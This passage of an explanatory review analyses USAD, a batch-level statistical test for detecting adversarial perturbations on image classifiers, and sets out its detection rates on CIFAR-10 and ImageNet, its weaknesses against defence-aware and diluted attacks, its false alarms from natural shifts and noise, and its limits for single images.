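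Here $\bar f_x$ is the average over the copies. Zhou and colleagues use 200 copies and σ = 1/255. On CIFAR-10, this noise has an L2 length of about 0.22, a quarter that of a perturbation that changes every value by 4/255.

The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, PCD, is the squared MMD between the two sets of matrices, with a kernel ρ that measures the similarity of two matrices:

$$\text{PCD} = \overline{\rho(\Sigma_x,\Sigma_{x'})} + \overline{\rho(\Sigma_y,\Sigma_{y'})} - 2\,\overline{\rho(\Sigma_x,\Sigma_y)}$$

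PCD can be high whether attacked images are unusually sensitive to noise or unusually stable, so it could still detect attacks that show the "false stability" seen in CLIP. It also differs from the test by Roth and colleagues, which looks for an average drift towards another class. PCD subtracts $\bar f_x$, which removes any shift that all the noisy copies share and leaves only their scatter.

Zhou and colleagues expected attacked images to be more sensitive to noise because they lie near the decision boundary. In a two-dimensional simulation, PCD was close to zero when the incoming points were 0.2 or more from the boundary and rose to 1.64 at a distance of 0.02, while VD barely changed. PCD also detected strong PGD attacks on real images, though such attacks often push images well past the boundary. We can't tell from the detection rates whether noise moved the features of those images more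 or less than usual.

### Combining the statistics

USAD combines the two numbers into one score:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix}\text{VD} & \text{PCD}\end{pmatrix}\hat\Sigma_A^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}\text{VD}\\ \text{PCD}\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma_A$ contains the variances and the covariance of VD and PCD, estimated from many pairs of clean batches. If u and w are VD and PCD divided by their standard deviations on clean batches, and r is their correlation, the score is

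$$T = \frac{u^2 + w^2 - 2ruw}{1-r^2}$$

When u and w are both 2, T is 8 if the statistics are uncorrelated and 4.4 if their correlation is 0.8. Two high values add less to T when the statistics usually rise together. A permutation test sets the threshold for T.

### Detection rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The main experiments used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They tested five attacks, with the maximum change to each pixel value set between 1/255 and 8/255. The table shows the percentage of batches detected under PGD when all 50 images in a batch were attacked. The tests were set to flag 5% of clean batches.

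| Dataset and test | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SAMMD | 19.2 | 20.0 | 83.2 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VD | 65.3 | 68.7 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, PCD | 25.1 | 25.7 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, USAD | 66.3 | 92.5 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet, SAMMD | 9.0 | 16.9 | 45.0 | 97.5 |
| ImageNet, VD | 7.4 | 33.5 | 91.9 | 100 |
| ImageNet, PCD | 15.2 | 75.5 | 93.9 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet, USAD | 21.7 | 81.3 | 99.4 | 100 |

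USAD detected attacks at least as well as SAMMD in every test and much better when the perturbations were small. The spread of the features contributed most to detection on CIFAR-10, while the response to noise mattered more on ImageNet at perturbation sizes of 1/255 and 2/255.

Some of the detection rates for weak attacks are less certain than they look. In another experiment in the same paper, also with five-step PGD on a ResNet-18 and batches of 50, USAD detected 77.9% of batches at 2/255, compared with 92.5% in the main results. PCD detected 31.3% at 3/255, compared with 92.4%. On ImageNet, all the batches for an attack came from the same 500 attacked images, so averaging over 1,000 of them gives less information than 1,000 independent batches would.

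The improvement was largest for small batches. This table gives the percentage detected on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels, was the best of the earlier tests.

| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2 | 48.6 | 83.2 |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2 | 97.8 | 100 |
| PCD | 48.6 | 82.8 | 100 |
| VD | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| USAD | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With ten images, USAD beat every earlier test by at least 24.8 percentage points. VD alone did just as well, so the 200 noisy copies of each image added nothing against this attack. The copies also make USAD slower. It needed 0.13 seconds for a batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images, while VD needed 0.016 seconds.

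### When only some of the images are attacked

A real batch would usually mix attacked images with clean ones. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of attacked images in batches of 50, again at 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of batches flagged.

| Test | 100% attacked | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 82.8 | 62.0 | 34.4 | 19.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
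| PCD | 99.6 | 95.2 | 35.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| VD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 77.8 | 6.0 |
| USAD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.0 | 35.0 | 3.8 |

When 20% of the images were attacked, USAD detected fewer than half as many batches as VD did alone. PCD was close to chance at that rate, and including it in USAD diluted the evidence from VD.

Larger batches make attacks easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. For a batch of n images and a reference set of m, the effective sample size is nm/(n + m), and when the attacked share of the batch halves, the defender needs an effective sample size about four times as large to detect the attack equally well. With 100 reference images, the effective sample size is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. The defender therefore has to enlarge the reference set as well.

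In a test with 100 reference images and stronger attacks of 8/255, USAD flagged 65.0% of batches of 50 images and 96.1% of batches of 1,000 when 10% of the images in each batch were attacked. When 2% were attacked, it flagged only 11.1% of the batches of 1,000, even though each contained 20 attacked images.

### Attackers who know the test

Against defence-aware attacks at 4/255, USAD detected 81.8% of fully attacked batches of 10 and 99.8% of batches of 20. For batches of 10, VD alone detected 18.6% and PCD alone 38.8%, each against an attack aimed at that statistic. USAD combines the two and was harder to evade than either alone by a surprising margin. The attacker may have been worse at optimising the combined score.

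USAD did much worse against a different defence-aware attack, detecting only 44.8% of batches even though each contained 50 attacked images. The attack's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.072, about a twelfth of the length of a 4/255 change to every value. The higher detection rates are therefore not a reliable guide to how USAD would do against the best available attack.

### Harmless differences from the reference set

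The 5% limit on false positives covers only clean batches from the same source as the reference set. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can also trigger the test if they affect the spread of the features or their response to noise. They checked one such change with CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of photographs of the same ten kinds of object. VD flagged 9.75% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and PCD flagged 7.77%. They did not report a figure for the combined test.

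Both statistics were much higher for attacked batches than for CIFAR-10.1 batches. With the thresholds raised until only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, VD still detected 99.93% of PGD batches and PCD detected 99.57%. This is good evidence that a defender can allow for a mild natural shift. But every image in the PGD batches was attacked, at 4/255, which is an easy case for both statistics. Higher thresholds would probably miss more of the weak or diluted attacks.

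The USAD experiments include no batches with Gaussian noise, blur or compression, so they have no equivalent of the matched-noise comparison for single images. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) provides the closest evidence. It tested general methods for detecting changes in a model's inputs, applying noise or FGSM to 10%, 50% or all of the images in batches from MNIST and CIFAR-10. One test compared the classifier's output probabilities, and another applied MMD to features from an untrained autoencoder. The table gives the percentage of batches flagged, with σ presumably in brightness levels.

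| Test and batch size | Noise, σ = 1 | σ = 10 | σ = 100 | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs, 100 images | 3 | 13 | 63 | 43 |
| Classifier outputs, 1,000 images | 10 | 23 | 87 | 83 |
| Autoencoder features, 100 images | 3 | 3 | 70 | 27 |
| Autoencoder features, 1,000 images | 7 | 30 | 100 | 40 |

Both tests flagged strong noise more often than FGSM and weak noise less often, so a defender could not tell from an alarm alone whether noise or an attack had caused it. The noise was not matched in size to the attack. Noise with σ = 100 does far more visible damage than a typical FGSM perturbation, so its high detection rates are unsurprising. Each figure also seems to come from only 30 runs. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the benchmark's results for several tests, with average errors of three to five percentage points.

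Other harmless changes also trigger alarms. When Rabanser and colleagues removed some or all of the images of one class, the test on classifier outputs flagged 40% of batches of 1,000. They also found a significant difference between MNIST's official training and test sets, which they traced partly to how people had drawn the digit 6, though it did not harm the classifier.

USAD might respond less to noise than to an attack of equal size, since Roth and colleagues found that noise changes a network's inner features less. But a smaller response is not enough to prevent false alarms. Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability of detecting any change that affects VD or PCD, including harmless noise, approaches 100% as both sets grow. If noise in every image changed the two statistics about as much as attacking 10% of the images does, USAD would flag well over half of the noisy batches of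 50.

So USAD can separate attacked batches from clean ones, and probably from batches with mild natural shifts, but nobody has shown that it can separate them from noisy ones. A defender who expects noisy images could add some to the reference set or set the threshold using noisy batches. Either change might make weak attacks harder to detect.

### What a batch test cannot do for one image

USAD cannot show whether a particular image was attacked. Its formula for spread divides by m(m − 1), which is zero for a single image, so the statistic is undefined. Rabanser and colleagues likewise note that their method cannot show whether a given sample is out of place.

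After an alarm, the defender can rank the images by how much each contributes to VD and PCD. If the batch is too spread out, for example, the images least like the others contribute most. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking the highest-ranked images first, but they don't guarantee that these are the attacked ones. An unusual clean photograph could also rank highly. Zhou and colleagues recommend following the batch test with a detector for single inputs. That detector's false alarms on noisy images would then matter again.

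An attacker who needs only one success can hide a single attacked image among ordinary inputs. With one attacked image in a batch of 50, USAD raised an alarm 5.0% of the time, no more than the false alarm rate the test allows for clean batches. The defender must also wait for a batch to fill, and unless the system holds back its answers until then, the attack may already have caused harm.

Batch tests are better suited to sustained attacks, or to checking data before training, where one source may supply many altered images. They can still produce many false alarms. A service that tests a million clean images a day in batches of 50 would run 20,000 tests. At a false positive rate of 5%, about 1,000 of those tests would wrongly flag a batch.
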